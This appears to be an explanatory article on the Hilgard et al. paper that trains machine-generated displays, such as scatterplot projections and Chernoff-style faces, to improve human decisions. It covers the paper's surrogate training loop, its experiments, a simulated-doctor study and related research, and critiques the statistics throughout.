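# "Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans": training machines to present problems so that people decide well

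## The proposal and how the training works

*Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2021) is a machine learning paper about decision aids, software that helps a doctor, a judge or a loan officer decide a case. Most decision aids give the person a prediction, such as a 30% chance that a borrower will default. The model in this paper instead turns the facts of a case into something a person can look at, such as a plot or a drawn face, and training adjusts that display until the people who look at it decide well. The paper calls this framework Mind Composed with Machine, written M∘M.

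"Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans" was written by three computer scientists, Sophie Hilgard and David Parkes of Harvard and Nir Rosenfeld of the Technion in Israel, and two members of Harvard's psychology department, Mahzarin Banaji and Jack Cao. They posted a first draft in May 2019 (Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019), when they still called the framework "Man Composed with Machine". Parkes's publication page lists a workshop version from the same year, and Hilgard was among the poster presenters that December at the *Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning* at NeurIPS. The final paper appeared in 2021 at the 38th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which, like NeurIPS, is one of the field's largest conferences. The group reworked the experiments between versions, so the drafts and the published paper report different numbers.

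Hilgard and colleagues object that designers of decision aids tend to treat making the machine more accurate and helping the person decide better as one goal. The two goals differ whenever people ignore a good prediction, follow a bad one, or know something the machine does not. They also draw on psychologists' argument that the quality of a decision depends on how the problem is presented. For example, they cite a 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who found that people reason better about probabilities expressed as counts (10 people in 1,000) than as percentages. People usually design such presentations by hand, but Hilgard and colleagues wanted a machine to learn one.

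### Putting a person where the predictor was

The idea comes from how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. In a network that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, the first layer receives the application as a list of numbers (interest rate, income, length of employment), combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. Each of these intermediate lists is an internal representation of the case. Nobody specifies what its numbers should mean. Training adjusts the weights until the final answers come out right, and this produces representations that make the last step easy. In a well-trained network, that step is often just a weighted sum and a cut-off, because the earlier layers have already rearranged the data.

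The network is f∘φ, which means "apply φ first, then f". Here φ (phi) turns a case into its representation, and f is the predictor at the end. Hilgard and colleagues replace f with a person. If h is the function from what a person is shown to what they decide, the system becomes h∘φ, and training now aims to find the φ for which h gives good decisions. A representation that suits a weighted sum may be useless to a person, so φ has to change when a person replaces f.

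In *Machine Learning for Humans*, Hilgard (2021) describes her profession's usual way of combining a person with a model, which is older than the paper's proposal. Engineers train a model on its own for accuracy, then pass its predictions to a person, often with an explanation. The person accepts, changes or rejects them. Hilgard, whose doctoral dissertation includes a reworked version of the paper, calls this the role of auditor and points out that nothing the person does feeds back into the model.

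Deferral is another arrangement. The system handles most cases alone and passes a case to a person when the person is predicted to do better. Engineers train one component to predict and another to choose which cases to hand over. In later versions, they train the two together, using data on how well the human expert performs. The person takes no part in the cases the machine keeps and gets no help with those it hands over. M∘M differs from both arrangements. A person decides every case, the machine determines only how each case is presented, and the quality of the person's decisions drives the training.

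The paper's notation makes these differences exact. Call a case x, and call whatever the machine gives the person about it the advice γ(x). The person's decision is a = h(γ(x)), where h is the human mapping, the unknown function from what a person sees to what the person decides. Under predictive advice, γ(x) = (x, ŷ): the person gets the case together with the machine's prediction ŷ = f(x). The designer chooses f to minimise the expected loss

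E[ℓ(y, ŷₐ)].

In this formula, y is the ground truth, the recorded correct outcome. The action that the prediction prescribes is ŷₐ, such as "approve" when the chance of repayment passes some threshold, and ℓ(y, a) is the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The formula doesn't include the person making the decision, so it measures the quality of that person's decisions only if they always do what the prediction prescribes, that is, if h(x, ŷ) = ŷₐ.

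Explanations and deferral fit the same scheme. With an explanation e, the advice is (x, ŷ, e). A system that can defer gives (x, ȳ), where ȳ is 0, 1 or "defer". The scheme then assumes that the person accepts every 0 and 1.

Representational advice presents the case in a new form without stating a prediction, and it does not assume that the person will comply. Hilgard adds that representations "generalize rather than oppose" predictions, since a bare probability is the best representation wherever it leads people to the best decisions. This is mathematically correct, but only if the designer's set of possible displays includes a bare probability. A system that can only draw faces, for example, cannot show a number instead.

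### The objective

With the person in place, the training problem for a set of m recorded cases reads:

minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, aᵢ), where aᵢ = h(φ(xᵢ)).

Here θ denotes the adjustable weights of φ. This is the usual way to train a classifier, except that aᵢ is a human decision. In the loan experiment, ℓ is 1 if the person approves a loan that later defaulted or denies one that the borrower repaid, and 0 otherwise.

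A person cannot read a vector of numbers, so Hilgard and colleagues split the advice into two parts, γ(x) = ρ(φ(x)). The embedding model φ turns the case into a vector z, and the visualization component ρ (rho) turns z into a picture. The designer chooses ρ beforehand, and training changes only φ. In the scatterplot experiment, φ is a grid of six numbers that projects three-dimensional points onto two dimensions, and ρ plots the result. For the loans, φ is a small network that outputs nine numbers, and ρ uses them to blend photographs of one actor into a face with a particular expression. Since ρ never changes, the researchers include it in h and write h(z) for what a person decides on seeing the picture drawn from z.

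The split narrows the problem considerably, because training searches for a good face, or a good angle from which to view a cloud of points, without having to invent faces or plots.

### Why one cannot train through a person

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little, then move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation, known as backpropagation, works backwards from the loss through each step of the network and needs a formula for every step. In h∘φ, the step h is a human being, and there is no formula to differentiate, so in the paper's words one cannot "backprop through h".

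Training without a formula, by changing a weight slightly and seeing whether a person's answer to the new picture changes, is hopeless. A loan decision is a yes or a no, and a barely different face will nearly always get the same answer, which doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. When the answer does change, the reason may be that the participant is tired or that a different participant is answering. A network also has a great many weights, and testing each one would require more human answers.

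So the authors build a stand-in. The surrogate ĥ ("h-hat") is a small neural network that they fit to recorded human decisions. It takes in a vector z and outputs a guess at what a person would decide on seeing the picture drawn from z. Because ĥ is a network, it has gradients. Training then alternates between people and surrogate:

1. Choose starting weights θ for the embedding model φ.
2. Draw a sample of n cases from the training data.
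3. Run each case through φ to get a vector, and draw the vector with ρ.
4. Show the pictures to people and record what they decide.
5. Fit ĥ to these records, so that it reproduces the decisions from the vectors.
6. Freeze ĥ. Attach it to φ and retrain φ, so that the decisions ĥ predicts match the ground truth.
7. Go back to step 2 with the new φ, and continue until the results stop improving.

In step 5, the surrogate learns to predict the answers people gave, including their mistakes. In step 6, the embedding model learns to produce pictures that lead people with those same habits of answering to correct decisions. "Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans" reports an example from the scatterplot task, where people label each plot as an X or an O. A participant who associates straight lines with X may end up with a projection fitted to that rule, in which many of the points in every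 X lie along a line.

The division also saves human effort, because people are needed only for step 5, while step 6 uses recorded outcomes, which are easy to obtain. In the loan experiment, people gave about five answers on each of 400 applications in the first round and were asked about only 200 applications in each later round. The training set for φ contained about 76,000 applications.

### How good the surrogate has to be

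The surrogate only has to be roughly right about the pictures that φ currently produces. The method does not need an accurate general model of human judgment, which would be a much larger achievement than anything in this paper. Hilgard and colleagues argue that even on the current pictures the surrogate need not match h closely, as long as its gradients push φ towards pictures on which people do better.

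The surrogates were crude. In the scatterplot task, participants saw forty points, while ĥ received only a six-by-six grid recording roughly how many points fell in each cell. In the loan task, participants saw the main figures of the application next to the face, while ĥ received only the nine numbers that determined the face. The direct evidence that a crude surrogate is good enough is thin. It comes from an appendix figure covering three rounds of training, in which accuracy rose although ĥ fitted the human answers poorly. Better, though indirect, evidence is that human accuracy rose over the rounds in both experiments with participants.

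*When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?* (Shen, 2026) gives a general condition for when a rough stand-in for the real loss is good enough, though it doesn't study models of people. A step that lowers the stand-in loss also lowers the real one if the gain is larger than the sum of two errors, one from the mismatch between the two losses' gradients and one from the losses' curvature. Both errors add up over repeated steps.

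The training goes back to people because the pictures change with φ, and these changes accumulate. After enough retraining, φ produces vectors unlike any that a participant has judged, and ĥ's predictions for them are unreliable. Leaving ĥ frozen for long is also risky because step 6 rewards φ for any vector that ĥ scores well, even when the score is high only because ĥ is wrong. New human answers expose such errors, and the next surrogate starts from the pictures φ now makes.

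### Starting points, penalties and stopping rules

Much of what makes the loop work in practice lies outside the objective, starting with the choice of initial pictures. If they are all meaningless to people, the answers are noise, ĥ learns nothing, and φ gets no useful training signal. The pictures must elicit answers that vary from case to case but show some consistency. For three-dimensional point clouds, almost any viewing angle preserves a trace of the shape, so a random start works. With four or more dimensions, or with faces, a random start isn't guaranteed to work.

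One remedy is to train φ first with an ordinary machine classifier on top, then discard the classifier. This steers φ towards the parts of the data that matter for the decision, and it suits displays made from the data itself, such as a selection of words from a review. But it doesn't make the result readable. In the 2019 draft, Hilgard and colleagues showed what a word-selection network chose for film reviews after this kind of training. The words were relevant, but for one positive review the network grouped "deplorable" with "gifted", by a logic no reader could follow. Hilgard later warned that a machine-only start may narrow φ too early and make useful displays harder to find when a machine can reach high accuracy using features that people cannot perceive, as in image recognition.

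For the faces, the authors instead chose the initial spread of expressions by hand. They trained φ as one half of a Wasserstein GAN until it produced a fairly even range of plausible faces. In this pair of networks, one produces samples and the other scores how far they are from a target distribution. This step did not use the loan outcomes, so at the start of the experiment a face had nothing to do with whether the borrower would repay. Any meaning it acquired later came from the training rounds.

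The loss also includes penalties, a technique called regularization. Some serve the usual purpose of keeping a network from memorising its training data. Others build in knowledge of what a good display looks like. In the scatterplot task, for example, a penalty keeps φ close to a pure rotation, so that it turns the cloud of points without stretching it.

The penalty in the loan task matters more for the paper's argument. The objective alone would allow φ to compute a prediction and encode it as a face, happy for "approve" and sad for "deny". If people followed the face, this would score very well, but the advice would be predictive rather than representational. The researchers saw the risk of faces collapsing into two types, so they added a second network, a decoder, trained to reconstruct the original application from z, and penalised φ for whatever the decoder could not recover. The total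 loss is α times the accuracy loss plus (1 − α) times the reconstruction loss, and in each round the researchers chose α by comparing the accuracy lost with the information retained. In this experiment, then, the difference between a representation and a disguised prediction depends on an added term and a weight set by eye.

The researchers took two more measures to deal with the scarcity of human answers. In early rounds, they fitted ĥ to answers from both the current and previous rounds, weighting them equally. They also tried to stop retraining φ before its pictures became too different from those people had judged. Every 50 passes of training, they estimated ĥ's uncertainty using Bayesian linear regression on its last layer. They planned to stop when the uncertainty had doubled, or after 2,000 passes at most. In the loan experiment, the uncertainty rule ended training early only in the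 first round. "Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans" leaves a consistent scheme for getting the most out of human answers to future work.

### What the method takes for granted

The framework covers decisions in which the only difficulty is predicting the outcome. It assumes a loss ℓ that the designer knows and the user shares. This assumption fits a lender who wants to avoid defaults, but it fits badly where people disagree about what makes a decision good, as they often do about bail or end-of-life treatment.

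Training also needs the correct answer for every training case, but such records are often incomplete. A lender, for example, learns only after granting a loan whether the borrower repays, and the paper's data consist of loans already made.

The method also assumes that h stays fixed. h can describe either a single person or a stable mix of people, and if users adapt to a display, the paper proposes treating h as the end point of that adaptation. This is mathematically convenient, but it leaves open what happens while users are still learning and whether their behavior ever settles.

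Finally, somebody has to choose the visual form. "Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans" says this will probably take deep knowledge of the field, and it restricts the machine to adapting a form that people have approved. Hilgard sets minimum conditions for the choice: users should opt in knowing how the system works and what it is meant to achieve, its goals should agree with theirs, and the display should not lead them to believe something untrue. The training objective doesn't enforce any of these conditions. It rewards any picture that leads to the right action, so a misleading picture could score as well as an honest one.

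Even if all the assumptions hold, training may stop at a mediocre result. Gradient descent generally finds a solution that no small change can improve, but that solution may not be the best one. Which solution it finds depends on the starting weights of both φ and ĥ. Using human participants makes the result depend more on chance. Hilgard and colleagues concede that if participants answer inconsistently, or if one round recruits people who judge differently from the rest, that round can push φ towards displays that serve later users poorly. They suggest borrowing from methods that make machine learning robust to unreliable data, but they did not test any.

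## Experiments with people: scatterplots, word summaries and loan decisions

People took part in the training in two experiments, one with twelve students and one with paid online workers. In another experiment, which appears only in the 2019 draft, people judged displays trained with the help of a simulated reader.

### A better angle on a cloud of points

In the scatterplot task, each case is a cloud of forty points in three dimensions. Seen from one direction, the points form an X or an O, and the participant has to say which. Their positions along that direction are random noise, so from most angles the cloud looks shapeless. Principal component analysis, the standard way to choose a two-dimensional view, picks the directions in which the data vary most. It fails here because the noise varies about as much as the shape.

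Hilgard and colleagues generated 1,000 such clouds and recruited 12 computer science students through Slack and email. The students watched an instructional video and then labelled plots in rounds of 15. After each round, the program fitted a surrogate to each student's answers and adjusted that student's projection. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. They did up to five training rounds, then started again from a random projection for up to five more. The published results come from this second phase.

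Mean accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth (p < 0.01 in a paired t-test). Nine of the twelve students reached 100%, and the program stopped as soon as a student labelled a whole round correctly. If those nine count as 100% in the fifth round, the other three must have averaged about 64%. That is slightly below the whole group's first-round mean, so the training seems to have achieved little for a quarter of the participants.

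Stopping at the first perfect round also inflates the final accuracy. A student whose true accuracy is 90% has about a one-in-five chance of getting 15 out of 15 in any round, and roughly a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in five rounds and being recorded at 100%. Luck can't explain the whole rise, though, because a student at the starting accuracy of 68% would get a perfect round only about three times in a thousand.

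To check whether the students had simply got better at telling Xs from Os, the researchers compared the first round of the training phase with the first round of the test phase. Both rounds used untrained projections, but by the test phase the students had already practised for up to five rounds. Accuracy improved by only 3%, so general skill at the task accounts for little of the 23-point gain. This comparison doesn't rule out a narrower kind of learning, in which a student gets used to one particular projection as it shifts from round to round. Testing for that would have required a group that saw the same fixed projection five times, which the experiment didn't include.

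The researchers also tried starting from a projection on which a machine classifier was fully accurate, but people found the resulting plots unintelligible. This supports the paper's premise more directly than the accuracy figures do, because the plots contained all the information needed to tell an X from an O, in a form that suited the classifier rather than human viewers.

### Choosing words from a film review

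A display can also help by leaving information out. In the 2019 draft, Hilgard and colleagues trained a network to pick a few words from a film review, so that a reader who saw only those words could tell whether the review was favourable. They used the first 40 words of each review from IMDB, not counting very common words.

Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, which would block the gradient again. The researchers therefore used a pointer network, which selects items from its input. It scales each chosen word by the probability of choosing it, which training can adjust in small steps, and passes the result to the surrogate. The surrogate estimates how positive or negative a reader would find each word.

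Labelling examples by hand was too slow without a crowd, so the researchers used a lexicon to simulate a reader during training. The lexicon gave plainly positive words a random weight between 0.5 and 1, plainly negative words one between −1 and −0.5, and all other words one between −0.1 and 0.1. People took part only in the test, where they judged 76% of the reviews correctly, compared with 78% for a machine classifier that had the full text.

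People scored only 65% with summaries from LIME, a tool for explaining a model's predictions. Hilgard explains that LIME feeds a model many altered copies of a case, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the importance of each feature. This experiment used LIME to explain a random forest, a classifier made of 500 decision trees.

LIME picks the words that influenced a classifier, which may not be very informative to a reader. A selection aimed at readers should work better, and it did, by eleven points. But readers' own answers never shaped the selection, so the result doesn't show whether the loop works with people in it. Simply displaying the words with the largest weights in the lexicon might have worked just as well. The authors also point out that the ground truth in sentiment tasks is itself a human judgment, so one can't expect people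 to outperform machines.

### Loan decisions beside a face

For the loan experiment, Hilgard and colleagues used records from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans online. They kept only loans that had ended in full repayment or default, and only facts that a lender would have known at the start. They also removed loans paid off in one lump sum. About 95,000 loans remained, of which 49% had defaulted, so guessing would be right about half the time. Ordinary loan portfolios have a far lower default rate, so the accuracies below don't carry over to them.

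The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker decided on 40 loan applications and, for each one, saw a face next to the application's most informative figures. The face represented a computer assistant, not the applicant, and workers had to pass a quiz on this point to continue. The instructions did not explain how to use the face. The researchers recruited new workers for every round so that practice could not carry over. After five training rounds, a sixth round tested the faces on 200 new loans. The published paper reports around 5,000 human decisions in total, while Hilgard's dissertation reports around 6,000.

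| Who decided, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers with the application figures only | 0.575 |
| Workers with the figures and the trained face | 0.69 |
| Workers with the figures and a model's predicted probability | 0.70 |
| The model alone | 0.73 |

In the first round, when the faces were still unrelated to the loans, workers decided less accurately with a face than without one, evidently because they were paying attention to it.

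"Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans" describes the 0.69 accuracy that workers reached with the face as 99% of their accuracy with predictive advice. But workers with no advice reached 82% of that accuracy, so the gains over no advice are more informative. Predictive advice added 12.5 percentage points and the face added 11.5, or 92% as much. The gap between 0.69 and 0.70 is two loans out of 200, which is far too few to rank the two kinds of advice.

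The accuracies are also for groups of workers. Several people judged each loan, and Hilgard and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that they scored the majority's answer. If people are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than the average voter. The average worker who saw a face therefore probably scored below 0.69.

The paper tests these results with a single one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) across all the conditions, which tests whether several group averages differ by more than chance would produce. It reports F(3, 196) = 2.98 and p < 0.03. Those values give a p of about 0.033, still under the usual threshold of 0.05. A significant ANOVA means that at least one group differs from another, but it doesn't identify which, so this result doesn't establish that the face worked better than no advice.

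Hilgard and colleagues expected crowd workers, who are not experts in lending, to follow a machine's predictions. It is hard to improve on the decisions of people who follow an accurate machine, so the researchers did not set out to beat predictive advice. Professionals depart from machine advice more often. No loan officers took part, so we can't know from this experiment whether they would gain more from a face than from a percentage, or ignore both.

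Crowd workers also made training harder. The researchers knew of only one earlier project that had fed human responses back into a learning system in this way, and that project's team had given up on crowd workers. Bonuses made no meaningful difference to performance in the loan task, and effort was difficult to measure directly. The paper cites an estimate that about a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers multitask or take breaks mid-task. The mix of workers also changes over time. To keep out careless workers and bots, the researchers admitted only US workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and added a reading test and a CAPTCHA.

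### Whether the faces carry more than a prediction

The researchers tested whether the faces conveyed only the surrogate's predicted decision, which the reconstruction penalty was meant to prevent. If so, the loan result would mean little for the paper's argument. They shuffled the faces among the loans for which the surrogate predicted "approve", and separately among those for which it predicted "deny", so each loan still had a face that pointed to the same answer. If workers took only a yes or a no from the face, the shuffle should have made no difference, but accuracy fell.

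So the faces conveyed more than a yes or a no, but perhaps only a single score. For example, a broad smile might mean "very likely to repay" and a faint one "slightly more likely than not". Shuffling would then put faint smiles on some excellent loans and broad smiles on some doubtful ones, so a worker who weighs the face against the figures would make more mistakes. Percentages shuffled in the same way would also mislead people.

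Hilgard and colleagues argue against the single-score reading using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. No single facial feature had an R² above 0.7 with the surrogate's predicted responses, or above 0.36 with the average human response. When people received predictive advice instead, their average response had an R² of 0.73 with the prediction.

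These figures don't settle the question either, because several features can together encode one score. If happiness equals the score plus an arbitrary amount that varies from loan to loan, and trustworthiness equals the score minus the same amount, neither has to correlate closely with the score, but their average equals it exactly. The results in the appendix are at least compatible with this, since trustworthiness, hue and eye gaze each had a substantial R² with the loan's interest rate (0.57, 0.48 and 0.42).

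In an earlier draft, Hilgard and colleagues reported that the best accuracy from any one facial feature was 0.695, as evidence that no single feature accounted for the whole result. They didn't specify what was being predicted. If it was repayment, then one feature did as well as workers did with the whole face, which would weaken their argument. The published paper omits the figure.

The faces do contain information about the application, since the penalty rewarded this. From the whole face vector, a linear model could recover the interest rate (R² of 0.79) and the loan term (0.57) fairly well, and income (0.23) and length of employment (0.13) slightly. It could not recover the ratio of debt to income (−0.03). The paper also calls the vector "mildly informative" about negative public records, but the R² there was −0.21. A negative R² means the model did worse than always guessing the average,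 so the vector had no predictive value for those records. The interest rate result is less impressive than it looks, because lenders charge more interest when they expect more defaults, and any face that tracked predicted risk would therefore reveal much of the rate.

Stronger evidence comes from a picture of 200 faces from the test set. Hilgard and colleagues grouped them by predicted probability, at about 0.2 and about 0.8, and the faces within each group still varied considerably, which a single score can't explain. But workers may not have used this variation. Shuffling faces only among loans with nearly equal predicted probabilities would test whether they did. If accuracy still fell, workers must have been using something beyond the score.

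When asked how they had decided, 83% of workers shown a face said they used the data at least as much as the advice, against 47% of workers given predictive advice. Hilgard and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the faces differently from numbers. However, workers who said they relied on the data also became more accurate as the faces improved. An earlier draft reported that their accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.65 (p < 0.001), though the published appendix describes the trend across types of worker as not statistically significant. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that workers may have misreported their method, that the face may have influenced them without their knowing it, or that only people good at reading the data kept relying on it once the advice had become good. If the face did influence people unknowingly, the 83% figure is weak evidence of how independently they judged.

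Workers' written comments are mixed. One worker treated the face as a simple scale, where a happier expression meant a better chance of repayment. Another looked beyond happiness and was confused by expressions that seemed "disingenuously happy". Hilgard concedes that any account of how people used the faces must be post hoc. Hilgard suggests that extreme faces may have marked unusual applications, good or bad, but a graded score would do that too.

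The scatterplot experiment doesn't have this problem, because the system applies the same linear projection to every cloud of points. It can't compute the answer for a particular cloud and draw a sign that reveals it. Whatever a student recognised in a plot came from the arrangement of the points. The experiment is small and artificial, but it demonstrates advice that isn't a prediction more clearly than the loan study does.

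### The choice of a face

In 1973, the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing data as faces, using fixed rules for which measurement controls which feature. M∘M replaces these rules with training on people's answers. Hilgard and colleagues chose faces because faces can vary in many ways at once and people take them in as a whole, quickly and without effort. Faces also have no built-in connection with loans, which suited an experiment on abstract displays. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that a neutral face shown when the system is unsure sends people back to the data, whereas a percentage may anchor their judgment.

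The argument also relies on people reading expressions similarly. The researchers recruited only in the United States to make their interpretations more consistent, so a display trained on these workers might not suit people elsewhere.

Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge concerns about discrimination in AI systems that use faces. Their main precautions were to use variations on a single actor's face and to make sure workers knew that the face was not the applicant's. In an earlier draft, they warn that adding features associated with a demographic group could perpetuate harmful stereotypes, and say that the faces are not meant to drive decisions in other contexts.

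That warning still partly applies to this design. Age was one of the features the system varied, and in the paper's own analysis it was the strongest sign of both the applicant's income and length of employment. A worker who knows that the face belongs to an assistant could still come to associate age with creditworthiness.

The authors' claims for the framework do not depend on faces. They mention landscapes and splashes of colour as alternatives, though workers would first have needed training to read them. Hilgard does not suggest that faces are the ideal display for loans, and thinks they may be more useful where emotion or social reasoning improves decisions, such as retirement planning.

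## When the person knows something the machine does not: a simulation and later studies

Doctors talk to their patients and loan officers may meet applicants, so the people who decide cases often know things that are missing from a model's data. In M∘M, this side information is written as s, and a person who has it makes the decision a = h(φ(x), s). Hilgard and colleagues see side information as one way for people to outperform machines, and they extended the training to produce advice that people can combine with what they know. They tested the extension in a simulation with no human participants, because crowd workers struggle to beat an accurate prediction even with extra facts, and because a simulation let them vary how users treat the advice.

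### An emergency room with an unseen delay

The simulated doctors estimate the health risk of patients arriving at an emergency room. The machine has four yes-or-no facts about each patient: diabetes, heart disease, race and income level. Only the doctor knows s, a whole number from 0 to 3 for how long the condition progressed before the patient arrived. The true risk is

y = diabetes + heart disease + s,

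and a patient is high-risk if y is above 3. Race and income don't appear in this formula. They merely correlate with the delay, for example because some groups have worse access to care, and this makes them useful to a machine that can't see s.

The advice is a small linear model. It multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, and the doctor sees the facts, the weights and the total. Since the total is a prediction, this is closer to predictive advice than the scatterplots or the faces are. But M∘M looks for the weights that lead to the best final estimate by the doctor, while ordinary regression picks the weights that predict y best on their own.

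A worked example with illustrative weights and no intercept shows why these can differ. A patient has both diseases, race = 1, income = 0 and s = 1, so y = 3, just below high risk. If every fact has a weight of 1, the model's total is 3, which is correct. But a doctor who always adds the delay, s, gets 4, a false alarm, because the race variable was already a proxy for the delay and the doctor has counted it twice. If the diseases have weights of 1 and race and income have weights of 0, the model's total is 2, and the doctor adds the delay to get the correct total of 3.

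If the same patient came in later with s = 2, the true risk would be 4. The model with four equal weights would still give 3, because none of its inputs has changed, and on its own it would miss the case. The model that uses only the diseases would give 2, and adding the doctor's 2 would give 4. The equal weights are close to what regression would find in the simulation, because Hilgard and colleagues drew s from a bell curve centred on the sum of race and income and then rounded it.

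### How the outcome stands in for the delay

To find weights that suit the doctor, M∘M needs a surrogate that responds to the delay, but the training data don't include the delay. Hilgard and colleagues therefore give the surrogate the outcome y, which they know for every training case. If two patients have identical facts on file but risks of 3 and 4, only the delay can explain the difference. With y, the surrogate can learn the doctor's average response to patients who had that outcome, instead of only the average over all possible delays.

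The surrogate has the form

ĥ = w·x + switch(w) × ŝ(x, y).

The model's total is w·x, and the surrogate ŝ is a weighted sum of the outcome y and the four facts. The switch is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the doctor uses side information when the model displays weights w. The surrogate only has to recover the delay's effect on the doctor's estimate, not the delay itself. After training, the surrogate and y are no longer needed, because the doctor supplies the side information s.

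### Four simulated doctors

Hilgard and colleagues wrote four rules for how a doctor might treat the advice. The "always" doctor adds s to the model's total, and the "never" doctor ignores s. The "or" doctor adds less of s when the model puts a large weight on race or income, because this doctor assumes the model already allows for the delay. The share added is σ(1/weight − 2), where the weight is the larger of the weights on race and income, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The share is 0.27 at a weight of 1, 0.5 at a weight of 0.5, and close to 1 as the weight approaches 0. The "coarse" doctor follows the same rule as the "or" doctor but knows the delay only roughly, treating 0 and 1 as 0, and 2 and 3 as 2.

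The accuracies below are averages over ten samples of 1,000 patients, with a fifth of each sample held back for testing. The machine-only model had an accuracy of 0.890 without a doctor.

| Simulated doctor | With the M∘M model | With the machine-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Or | 1.0 | 0.894 |
| Coarse | 0.951 | 0.891 |
| Never | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Always | 1.0 | 0.674 |

With the machine-only model, the "or" doctor sees large weights on race and income, so adds only a small part of the delay and hardly improves on the machine. M∘M puts weight only on the two diseases, so this doctor adds the whole delay and gets every case right. The "always" doctor does 22 points worse with the machine-only model than the machine does alone, despite having information the machine lacks.

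*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this failure with a general mathematical model. In the model, a person who combines a machine's signal perfectly with their own knowledge, accounting for any overlap between the two, can never do worse than they would without the signal. Overlap reduces the signal's benefit, but the person does worse only if they misuse the signal, as the "always" doctor does by counting the delay twice.

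M∘M can't help the "never" doctor, but it does no harm. To match the machine's accuracy for this doctor, it has to keep using race and income. The objective contains no rule against using race, so race drops out of the model only when it interferes with the doctor's own knowledge. No single model therefore suits a hospital with all kinds of doctor. A model that uses only the diseases is ideal for the "always" doctor but gives the "never" doctor no information about the delay.

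### Doctors written to suit the method

The simulation's design makes the perfect scores less impressive. The authors wrote the doctors' rules, and the surrogate has nearly the same form, the model's total plus a switch times the delay. The risk formula also makes the delay exactly recoverable, because s = y − diabetes − heart disease, a weighted sum of the kind ŝ can compute. Real outcomes also depend on treatment and luck, so they would give only a rough indication of what a doctor knew. The simulation shows that the method can work when the surrogate is well matched to the user. It isn't evidence that real doctors behave like the "or" doctor, or that they look at the weights.

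The simulation also doesn't test whether a doctor with the model does better than a doctor working alone. Every rule starts from the model's total, so there is no unaided doctor to compare with. A doctor who added the two diseases to the delay would be right every time without a machine.

The paper's descriptions of the simulation are also inconsistent. The main text describes the diseases and the delay as independent, but the appendix ties heart disease to income and diabetes to race, and the delay depends on both race and income. This doesn't affect the perfect scores, because the two diseases plus s equal y whatever the correlations. The appendix also defines the "or" doctor's switch using the patient's race and income, while the main text uses the model's weights. Under the appendix's definition, the weights would not change how much of the delay the doctor adds. This is probably a slip,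 because the surrogate's switch takes the weights as input.

The "or" doctor is realistic in one respect, since people may read meaning into the advice itself. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) is a theoretical study of an algorithm that reveals only some of the facts of a case. If users also consider why it revealed those facts, the best algorithm is more complex and may confuse users who take the facts at face value.

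### Users who learn from what they see

The simulated doctors never change their habits, in line with the framework's assumption that h is fixed. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) worked out what an algorithm should show to a person who learns with practice. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent facts, and the algorithm chooses which facts the person sees. The person may give a fact the wrong weight. If its true weight is a and the person's is b, hiding the fact adds a² to the expected squared error, and showing it adds (a − b)². For a single decision, showing a fact with a positive weight therefore helps only if b is between 0 and 2a, so a person can overrate a fact by up to double and still benefit from seeing it.

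In one example, a doctor can run three tests with true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor weights the 0.2 test correctly, slightly overweights the 0.1 test at 0.15, and badly overweights the 0.3 test at 0.8. The doctor's expected error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.14 with none. For a single patient, the best choice is to leave out only the 0.3 test, the most informative one, which gives an expected error of 0.0925.

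The better choice of tests changes when the doctor sees several patients. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Running all three tests then gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Leaving out the most informative test gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns that test's weight. By the third patient, running all three tests has the lower total error.

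Noti and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy that shows the same set of facts throughout. That set becomes more informative as people learn faster or as the designer cares more about future cases. M∘M scores a display by the decisions people make with it now, so in this example it would leave out the misread test, and the doctor would not learn to read it. Noti and colleagues also point out that there is no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for a doctor and manipulating the doctor.

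This theory has not been tested with participants, and it assumes that people's beliefs approach the truth if they use a fact often enough. In practice, doctors may never find out how a case ended. The model also assumes that facts are independent, which rules out the double counting in the emergency room, where race and income correlate with the delay. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports some experimental evidence of learning among participants who made repeated risk predictions. They also responded more to advice when it was scarce. But people who learn from an algorithm can also copy its limitations. The algorithm in that experiment never predicted a risk of zero, while people without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions.

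### Person and machine against the better of the two

Hilgard and colleagues end their paper with the hope that mind and machine together "can do better than either alone". Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea on people in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. Participants classified pictures with the help of one similar example from each class, chosen by a network, but saw no prediction. The researchers trained the network both to classify the pictures and to match crowd workers' judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third. They collected 4,000 of these judgments for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

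| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| By a network trained on classes and human similarity judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| By a network trained on classes only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| No person: the classifier alone | 97.5% | 97.3% |

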